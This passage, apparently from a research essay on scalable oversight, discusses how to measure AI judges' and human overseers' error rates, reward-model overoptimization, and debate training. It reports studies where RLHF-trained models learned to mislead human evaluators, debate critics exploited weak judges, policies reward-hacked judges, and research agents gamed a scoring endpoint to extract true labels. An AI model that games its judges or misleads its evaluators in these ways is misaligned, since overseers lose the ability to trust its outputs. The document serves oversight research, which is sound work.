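The researchers grouped the results by whether the model was wrong, not by whether each participant's first guess was wrong, so the wrong belief in this experiment was trust in the model. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but misleading search results could also have persuaded people who had never seen the model's answer. Ten people who did the research without AI help were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 of the others, but the group is too small to settle the question.

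The study also casts some doubt on the encouraging 2022 sandwiching results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found that, on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. This strategy can be more accurate on average than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody is good at spotting the model's mistakes, but it will help less as models learn what people know.

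A laboratory that relies on human overseers should therefore report their accuracy separately for cases where the model was wrong. It should also measure whether more time improves their accuracy on these cases, because careful research could raise their overall accuracy while making them more confident in the model's wrong answers.

### When the average is enough

The case for using averages is strongest when each mistake does little harm and the harms add up. If a judge approves 10 minor bugs a day and each takes an hour to fix, the fixes take about 10 hours a day, and it hardly matters which bugs they were. A modest random sample is enough to estimate this total, whereas measuring errors on rare cases takes thousands of trials or strong assumptions.

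In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build a safety argument on a limited error rate. In their hypothetical example, an AI research agent works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent can make some mistakes without causing an unacceptable outcome. They expect random errors in human judgements to cancel out during training, but not systematic errors.

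An average is not quite enough even here. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which bad outputs will get through, so they assume that every error has the worst possible result and ask how many bad actions would cause an unacceptable outcome. This is stricter than necessary for a non-scheming model, whose mistakes do not serve a common goal. But mistakes with a shared cause could still add up to serious harm.

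The average is much less useful when one mistake could be ruinous. If each use has a probability *p* of ending in a ruinous miss, the chance of at least one in *N* independent uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in a million uses is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires an error probability of about 1 in 100 million per use. By the rule of three, the staff would need about 300 million error-free trials to demonstrate that, which is more than any laboratory will check by hand.

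Combining checks could make the task manageable. If two checks each miss 1 ruinous output in 10,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100 million. The staff could test each check on about 30,000 known bad outputs, which is expensive but possible. However, the judges that Jain and colleagues tested did not make independent mistakes, so the staff would also have to test the two checks together on the hardest cases they could find.

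People on both sides could accept most of this. It is less clear whether anyone can tell in advance which outputs might be ruinous. Christiano separates low-stakes problems from catastrophes, and says in *low stakes alignment* that he knows how to define the first but not quite how to formulate the second. A command to delete a database is easy to recognise as dangerous, but a routine-looking change might stop a company's backups from working, and nobody would find out until they needed them. If the staff cannot tell changes like this from ordinary work, a low average error rate is not enough to justify relying on the judge for any of the work.

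## Whether verdicts hold up when a model is trained on them

Training a model on a judge's verdicts selects for outputs that are more likely to fool the judge, as in the earlier example of a judge that usually missed permission bugs. Every error rate given so far was measured on outputs that had not been selected this way.

Suppose a policy gets 1,000 programming tasks. It can write a working program for 800 of them and always fails at the other 200. The judge approves every working program and 5% of broken ones. With one attempt per task, the judge approves about 10 broken programs, or 1.2% of everything it approves. Now let the policy try each task up to 20 times and submit the first program that the judge approves. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 broken programs gets through is

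1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The judge now approves a broken program for about 128 of the 200 impossible tasks, and nearly 14% of approved programs are broken. The judge is no worse at reading programs than before, and the policy is not planning to deceive.

In practice, the mistakes may not be independent. Perhaps the judge misunderstands 10 of the 200 tasks and approves anything written for them. The count then stays at 10 however many extra attempts the policy makes. Or perhaps the judge approves any program with a certain feature, which 5% of broken programs have. Training can teach the policy to include that feature every time, and then all 200 get through. The judge would have a 5% false acceptance rate on an ordinary held-out test in all three cases.

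### How true quality rises and then falls

Overoptimization is researchers' term for the damage done by optimizing too hard for an imperfect score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which gives each output a numerical score, and treated that score as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate the large model's choices between pairs of outputs. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy reward, which the policy is optimized to raise.

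They measured optimization pressure by how far the policy had moved from where it started. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ π(*y*) × ln(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy writes only outputs from a group that used to turn up one time in a thousand, in the same proportions as before, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

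The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-*n* selection, in which the policy writes *n* outputs and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. We can work out the KL divergence exactly. Rank all outputs from 0 to 1 by proxy score. A single output is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of *n* lands at position *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

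KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is about 2.0 for the best of 20 outputs, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward *R*, measured from a starting value of zero, followed one curve for best-of-*n* selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

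Here *α* reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and *β* how strongly overoptimization eats into the gains. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. Setting the slope to zero shows where the true reward peaks:

best-of-*n*: *d* = *α*/(2*β*)

reinforcement learning: *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1)

For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at a true reward of 1 when *d* = 2, which takes about 150 samples. The true reward falls to 0.75 at *d* = 3, or about 22,000 samples, and to zero at *d* = 4, where the policy is no better than when it started. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gains vanish at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

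Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, and more training data generally helped too.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because the policy moves towards outputs unlike those the proxy was trained to score. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than expected but keeps rising.

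A laboratory cannot use these formulas to calculate a safe amount of training in advance, because estimating *α* and *β* requires the true reward. It also cannot apply a KL limit from one method to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* selection for the same improvement, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a lot. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

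Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement learning curve from the original experiment also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Removing the explicit judge therefore does not prevent overoptimization.

### How far the data can take a policy

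Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how *α* and *β* depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the proxy learned from *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most *K*, and true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

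*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request.

The bound combines two limits. The term in *K* arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can favour good responses only to a limited degree. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, so the data contain no information about the rest. Even a policy that always picked the best relevant response among those 2*M* could not do better than this second limit.

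Once *K* passes the data term, further training cannot raise the ceiling, and the policy risks learning the proxy's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is slow. If the data increases a thousandfold, with *pM* rising from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the useful KL budget grows from about 7.6 to 14.5, and the ceiling on the gain rises by less than 40%, from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

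The test of the rule used a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the source of true quality. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward that each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(ln *M*), as predicted, though this formula fitted no better than ln *M* for the smallest proxy and very slightly worse with noisy labels. Under either formula, the benefit of extra data falls off quickly.

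This rule is more useful for planning than the 2022 curves, but it is not yet a rule for approving a judge. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the starting model had already written, rather than training a policy. The rule also needs a value for *M*, and a general-purpose AI model prompted to act as a judge has no obvious one.

### Training that misleads people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers judging the answers had three minutes per question and could see the text, while programmers judging the code had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

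The training did not use these people's verdicts. For the reading questions, the reward came from a model of human judgement. One version of that model was trained on judgements of the same task, and another on general preferences between chatbots. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
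|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the models were right only slightly more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they did not rise just because harder questions were left.

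Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the results either, because programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Nobody designed the rewards to teach deception, and the models did not need to intend it. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at finding flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger, but little better than chance on code from ordinary training. A laboratory therefore can't rely on a tool for catching deliberate deception to find errors that training has selected for.

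The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well careful experts would review current systems. But in later experiments with AI judges and more capable models, approval also rose while accuracy stagnated or fell.

### Debate during training

Most debate experiments in earlier sections tested whether a debate improves a judge's verdict on fixed outputs. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates and reported the first increase in judge accuracy from doing so. Their debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. It was still unclear whether debate would keep a judge from being misled when its verdicts train a policy to produce its own answers.

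Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen while the policy trained. The judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

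Each problem had a known final answer that the judge never saw. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge gave eight verdicts on it. The reward was the share of verdicts that approved the solution. In debate, a critic argued that the solution was wrong before the judge ruled. If the solution received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*. One model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques, and the researchers used the known answers only for measurement.

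In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth, declined steadily. One way of winning approval without improving the mathematics appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the policy's accuracy remained near its peak.

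| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, but that is only two percentage points. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. It pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, but had only one run trained on true answers.

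Comparing the peaks understates the practical benefit of debate, though. To get 72.6% from the baseline, a laboratory would have to stop training at the peak, which it can't identify without the true answers. A method that stays near its peak is much safer for work that nobody can easily check.

Debate also trained the policy more slowly, because it used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. Debate may have held up longer partly for this reason. Comparing the two methods at the same distance from the starting policy, as well as after the same number of steps, would help show whether it did.

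The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than before. Adding a critic kept the judge's MCC more stable, and letting the policy answer the critic helped further, making the policy nearly as accurate as under ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The weaker judge's MCC started lower than in that ordinary debate but declined at a similar rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. If they are right, a few measurements during training could be more informative than a good score before it.

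Debate worked only with a word limit on the critic. In early runs without one, the critic's messages grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Instructions were not enough to restrain the critic. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for winning.

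Bad habits also seem to transfer easily to new problems. With only a fifth of the training problems, training on true answers generalised much worse, while training on the judge's verdicts lost less. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. This resembles the earlier example in which one feature of a program always wins approval, so new tasks alone may not protect a judge.

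### When the critic exploits the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B models to debate mathematics problems before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The policy's accuracy rose, ending between the levels reached with consultancy and with training on true answers. But in the longer debates, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the critic learned to get the judge to reject correct solutions. Agreement also fell, but more slowly, with a judge as capable as the debaters.

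Accuracy probably kept rising because a reward only has to favour right answers over wrong ones. Suppose a judge at first approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and later approves 40% and 5%. It would now be a bad filter because it rejects most right answers. But a right answer is still much more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward, so the policy can keep learning. Conversely, a judge with few errors overall can be a poor reward if its remaining errors are easy for the policy to learn to exploit.

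Wells and colleagues blame two features of their debates: the critic always gains from a rejection, and it has the last word. The critic in DeepMind's two-turn debates had both advantages, yet the judge held up. Word limits may explain the difference. Another plausible reason is that the DeepMind problems were harder for the starting policy, so it had more to gain from better mathematics. Wells and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy is also preliminary, because they plotted runs from a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

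### Selection as a cheap rehearsal

Because training runs are expensive, a laboratory might first try best-of-*n* selection. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* for 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. They could then see what happened when the policy, the critic or both chose the outputs that did best with the judge. This cost about $500 per question, mostly for the replies.

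On programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest raised the policy's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On the logic puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points even without a critic, so selecting by the same judge's scores could improve accuracy on one kind of task and lower it on another. Letting the policy reply to the critic helped with programming and logic but hurt in formal mathematics.

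Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy, which suggests that a fixed critic might be enough, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. The results may differ because mild selection gives a policy little chance to get around a fixed critic, and Gould and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have applied enough pressure.

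Choosing the best of 10 outputs produces a KL divergence of only 1.4. It can make any output at most 10 times as likely, so a trick that appears in one output per million will still be very rare. But if each round of training doubled the odds of a trick that began at one in a thousand, the trick would appear in about half of all outputs after ten rounds. Best-of-*n* also treats each question separately, so it cannot show a policy learning a trick on one question and using it on the next.

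Gould and colleagues see good results under selection as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. That seems the right way to use the method. If the laboratory's judge fails when it picks the best of 10 programs, the staff can skip the training run, but they still need to do one if the judge passes.

### What a criterion has to specify

"The judge is robust to training" is too vague to test. A usable criterion has to state the training method, the number of steps, the tasks, the judge's prompt and any limits on the debaters. It should also give the KL divergence from the starting policy, because the same number of steps at a higher learning rate can change the policy far more. A result from best-of-*n* selection does not carry over to reinforcement learning, nor does a result with a 100-word critic carry over to one that can write at any length.

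The staff then have to measure the judge's errors on the current policy's outputs at several points during training, using answers that play no part in the reward. They should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, since Wells and colleagues found a collapse that was mostly false rejections, while Wen and colleagues found a large rise in false acceptances. The Matthews correlation coefficient is a useful single number for spotting trouble, but it does not show which kind of error is growing, and it can change just because wrong outputs have become rarer.

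Measuring the false acceptance rate requires more checking as the policy improves, because only broken programs can reveal false acceptances. If the share of broken programs falls from 20% to 5%, staff must check four times as many programs to measure the rate with the same precision. With only 200 broken programs at each checkpoint, small differences in the measured rate between checkpoints are weak evidence of a real change.

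The criterion has to cover true performance as well as the judge's error rates, because a policy can keep improving under a bad judge. It has to state whether true performance must still be rising, or at least not falling, at the planned end of training. A rising reward does not count as evidence of this. Staff who use true answers to pick the best checkpoint need a fresh sample to measure that checkpoint's performance, as they do when choosing a prompt.

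Finally, the test should train the model further than the laboratory plans to. If the plan is to train for 1,000 steps, the staff could continue a test run to step 2,000. True performance changes little near its peak, so a good result at step 1,000 does not show whether the policy is still improving or about to get worse. If true performance has only one peak and is at least as high at step 2,000 as at step 1,000, the peak comes after step 1,000. Both figures are estimates, so a small apparent gain would not be enough to establish this. How much further the test should go depends on how closely the real run will match it, and no amount of extra training in the test is enough if the method later changes.

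Several test runs are better than one, because a policy might find the judge's weakness in only some of them, but a few clean runs are still weak evidence. If three independent runs all pass, the chance that a run fails could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 5%. Few laboratories could afford enough runs to get this figure down to 1%. Laboratories should therefore make the same measurements during the real run and stop it if the judge begins to fail.

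### Retraining the judge along the way

One objection is that all this applies only to a frozen judge. Developers can retrain the judge on fresh labels of the policy's latest outputs, and repeat this before the policy learns to exploit the updated judge. The new training data would then include the permission bugs that the old judge missed.

The 2022 curves support this up to a point. Suppose the laboratory divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and retrains the judge before each one. If every stage follows the reinforcement learning curve from its own starting point, the true reward at the end is

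*R* = *k* × (*d*/*k*) × (*α* − *β* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*)

Retraining adds *βd* ln *k* to the true reward and moves its peak *k* times as far away. With enough stages, any planned amount of training would end before the peak.

Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. It assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same for every new judge and that the distances add together. It also leaves the losses from random noise in the judge unchanged.

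The more serious problem is that the fresh labels may be wrong, while the formula assumes they are always right. If they come from people who miss nine out of ten permission bugs, the new judge learns that most programs with those bugs are fine. More frequent retraining would then fix only the mistakes that people notice. Wen and colleagues showed that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors even when their own verdicts are not the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues as part of a hypothesis that a policy and a judge which adapt to each other often stabilise shared blind spots. This is a reason to test for the problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem will occur.

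Retraining the judge is still likely to help if the labels come from careful experts or reliable tests, and a frozen judge's verdicts would probably hold up less well. But the schedule alone doesn't show whether the judge was retrained often enough. The laboratory would have to test the whole procedure, including how often it retrains the judge and who supplies the labels. It would also need to compare the judge's verdicts with a ground truth that neither the judge nor those labellers produced.

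## Relative and absolute standards of comparison

A relative claim is that a new oversight method beats an alternative. An absolute claim is that its error rate is below a stated level, such as 5%. Suppose the laboratory tests its judge with and without a critic on the same 200 broken programs. The judge wrongly approves 20 of them on its own and 12 with the critic. The relative claim looks true, but the absolute one looks false because 12 out of 200 is 6%.

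Relative claims often need less data than absolute ones. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10 programs only when working alone, 2 only when helped by a critic, and 10 in both cases. If the critic made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen only about 4% of the time, so the critic probably helps. But the actual false acceptance rate with the critic could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Relative claims also tolerate some errors in the ground truth, because a mislabelled program often counts against both methods.

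### What beating each comparison point shows

| Comparison point | What a better result shows |
|---|---|
| No oversight (approve everything) | The overseer catches enough bad work to make up for the good work it refuses |
| People without AI help | AI help improves people's verdicts |
| An AI judge alone | An addition such as a critic improves the judge's verdicts |
| Open consultancy (one model argues for the answer it chose) | An opponent adds something to the model's own case |
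| Current practice | Switching methods would reduce errors |
| Training on true answers | Usually nothing does better, so this serves as a ceiling |

A method can do better than one baseline and worse than another. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people did better after chatting with a model than they had alone, but worse than they would have done by accepting all of its answers.

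Debate has a similarly mixed record in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On questions about articles hidden from the judges, debate helped three of the four judges, but all four did better when they could read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 but hurt the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

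Current practice matters most for a decision because it will continue if the laboratory changes nothing. But it is hard to reproduce in an experiment, since volunteers with a time limit may not work like a company's own reviewers.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often report a method's position between a floor and a ceiling, known as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

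*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) to measure how well a strong model learns from a weaker model's faulty labels. The floor was the weak model's performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched its performance with true labels.

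GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. Strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better training methods. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

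A high PGR is compatible with almost any error rate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the policy's peak accuracy was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with true answers, so

PGR = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 ≈ 45%

Yet a quarter of the answers were still wrong after debate training. With a floor of 99%, a result of 99.45% and a ceiling of 100%, the PGR would also be 45%, but only 0.55% of the answers would be wrong. The ceiling can also be poor. In the debate experiment it was 77.3%, so even a PGR of 100% would have left 22.7% of the answers wrong.

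PGR also depends on the choice of floor. The 45% figure uses another training method's performance as the floor, whereas Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's own performance. The judge in the debate experiment could solve 66.7% of the problems on its own. With that as the floor, debate recovers about 76% of the gap, and training on the judge's verdicts alone recovers about 56%. Either floor is legitimate, but a PGR means little unless researchers specify which one they used.

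### When the floor and ceiling are close

The PGR of 45% is a rough estimate, because dividing by a small gap magnifies measurement error. The gap in the debate experiment was 4.67 percentage points, so a one-point error in the result changes the PGR by about 21 points. The PGR would be 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its confidence interval, and 66% if the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval.

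When the gap between floor and ceiling is smaller, the ratio can become meaningless. Suppose the true floor is 90%, the true ceiling is 90.5%, and the staff measure each on a separate sample of 1,000 tasks. The measured ceiling will be below the measured floor about 35% of the time, and any method that beats the floor will then get a negative PGR. One extreme ratio can dominate an average over many datasets. Burns and colleagues reported the median over 22 language datasets, which gives such ratios much less weight.

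Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was large. A large gap makes the PGR more stable, but also gives new methods a lot of room to improve. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. They tested only one method and scored it in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that the other methods would fail too.

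The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the agents' hacks, but 0.97 is still the best score from many attempts on the same test. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence, because the agents developed the method on chat data.

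A laboratory cannot tell from the PGR alone whether a policy or a judge is good enough to use. Researchers should therefore report the floor, result and ceiling with their confidence intervals, and treat the PGR as a summary.

### Weak baselines

A gain looks bigger when the baseline is poor. In many consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the consultant an answer at random, so it often has to defend an answer it would reject. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right half the time. Assigning wrong answers probably accounts for some of debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with the model judges that Khan and colleagues tested.

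Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose its answer. Suppose a judge believes consultants 80% of the time when they argue for the right answer and 60% of the time when they argue for the wrong one. With random assignment, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

If the consultant chooses, and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the accuracy is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

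If the judge were right 75% of the time after a debate, debate would score 15 percentage points higher than the first format (60%) and one point lower than the second (76%).

Roger would also train the consultant to be as convincing as possible and then use the answer the consultant chooses. If true answers are easier to argue for, this training should favour them. The method could beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the judge's scores average 55 for arguments for the right answer and 45 for arguments for the wrong one, both with a standard deviation of 20. A debate that compares one score of each kind picks the right answer only 64% of the time. A consultant that has learned from many examples that right answers score better on average would always choose them.

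A debate researcher who replied to Roger defended random assignment. If the model is already right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with it, which makes it hard to see how much any oversight method helps. The researcher thought the proper comparison was with open debate, in which the policy also chooses its answer. Another commenter objected that arguments can be less convincing side by side than alone. A model could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one of these arguments might accept it.

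Roger agreed that random assignment is useful for debugging debate. But a laboratory choosing a method for real work should compare debate with open consultancy, since nobody would deploy a model that defends random answers.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared open consultancy with open debate, without training the models on the judges' verdicts. On questions about articles the judges couldn't see, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But they found consultants about equally convincing whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more accurate after a debate. Open consultancy can therefore produce higher overall accuracy even though judges accept more of the model's wrong answers.

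Researchers can also weaken a baseline by accident, as Elasky and colleagues did when they instructed the judge to distrust the policy's defence.

### Agent score difference

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that does not depend on how often the policy chooses the right answer. It compares how well the policy would do with the judge by arguing for the truth and by arguing for a falsehood. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the policy has argued for it, and *p*𝒻 the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the policy has argued for that one. The agent score difference is

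ASD = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*𝒻

For the judge who believes 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations. A positive ASD means that the policy does better by telling the truth.

Sudhir and colleagues use a method they call OpenTrust to explain why judge accuracy is not enough. In OpenTrust, the policy chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge that always believed it would be more than 90% accurate on that sample without providing any oversight. OpenTrust's ASD is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because the judge would believe a false answer just as fully as a true one.

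They tested several methods on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For this test they used a version of ASD equal to 2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*𝒻), which can range from −2 to 2.

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 1.0 but beat the judge alone by less than 0.2. Reporting only the first comparison would make debate look far more useful than it does when compared with the judge alone. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, so the exact differences should be read with caution.

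Judges with the same ASD can have very different error rates. A judge who believed 8% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones would also have a logarithmic ASD of 0.29. Its verdicts might still work as a training reward, but as a filter it would reject nearly all good work. ASD is also an average, and Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well. If the laboratory wants to use its judge as a filter for a non-scheming policy, error rates on that policy's real outputs are more informative than ASD.

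### Choosing the best method or waiting for a good one

A relative standard makes sense when the work will go ahead anyway. Suppose the policy's programs will reach users next week, and tired reviewers currently approve 15% of the broken ones. If the staff rejected a judge that approves 6% because it missed an absolute limit of 5%, they would be keeping a worse method.

If the work can wait, though, the staff need an absolute limit on a judge's error rate, based on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the laboratory wants to let the policy change customers' databases without asking anyone, and the best of three judges approves 6% of the commands that would destroy data. That judge may still be unfit for the job, and comparing it with the other two would not reveal this. Burns and colleagues likewise argue that strong benchmark results alone cannot justify the trust that high-stakes uses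 require.

A better method can also lead to more harm if its lower cost leads a laboratory to do more work. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 programs a month, of which 200 are broken, and approve 10% of the broken ones, or 20 programs. A judge that costs less approves only 5% of broken programs, so the laboratory has the policy write 10,000 programs a month. Now 2,000 are broken and the judge approves 100 of them. The change may still be worthwhile, since there are also ten times as many working programs, but the lower error rate alone is not enough to show that it is.

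The laboratory should use the absolute standard to decide whether to go ahead and the relative standard to choose a method. If the work is already under way and no method meets the limit, it should use the best available method and restrict what the policy may do until a better one exists.

### Non-inferiority margins

Medical researchers often face a similar choice. A new drug might be cheaper or have fewer side effects than the standard one, so doctors would accept it even if it were slightly less effective. Before the trial, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for the loss lies entirely below the margin.

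The laboratory could use the same approach to replace expensive human reviewers with its judge. Suppose the staff set a margin of two percentage points and test both on 2,000 broken programs. The reviewers approve 160 (8%) and the judge approves 170 (8.5%). Of these programs, 90 fooled only the judge and 80 fooled only the reviewers. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about

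(90 − 80)/2,000 + 1.96 × √(90 + 80)/2,000 ≈ 1.8%

This is below two points, so the judge passes. With only 200 broken programs and the same proportions, the upper limit would be about 4.5 points and the judge would fail. A finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

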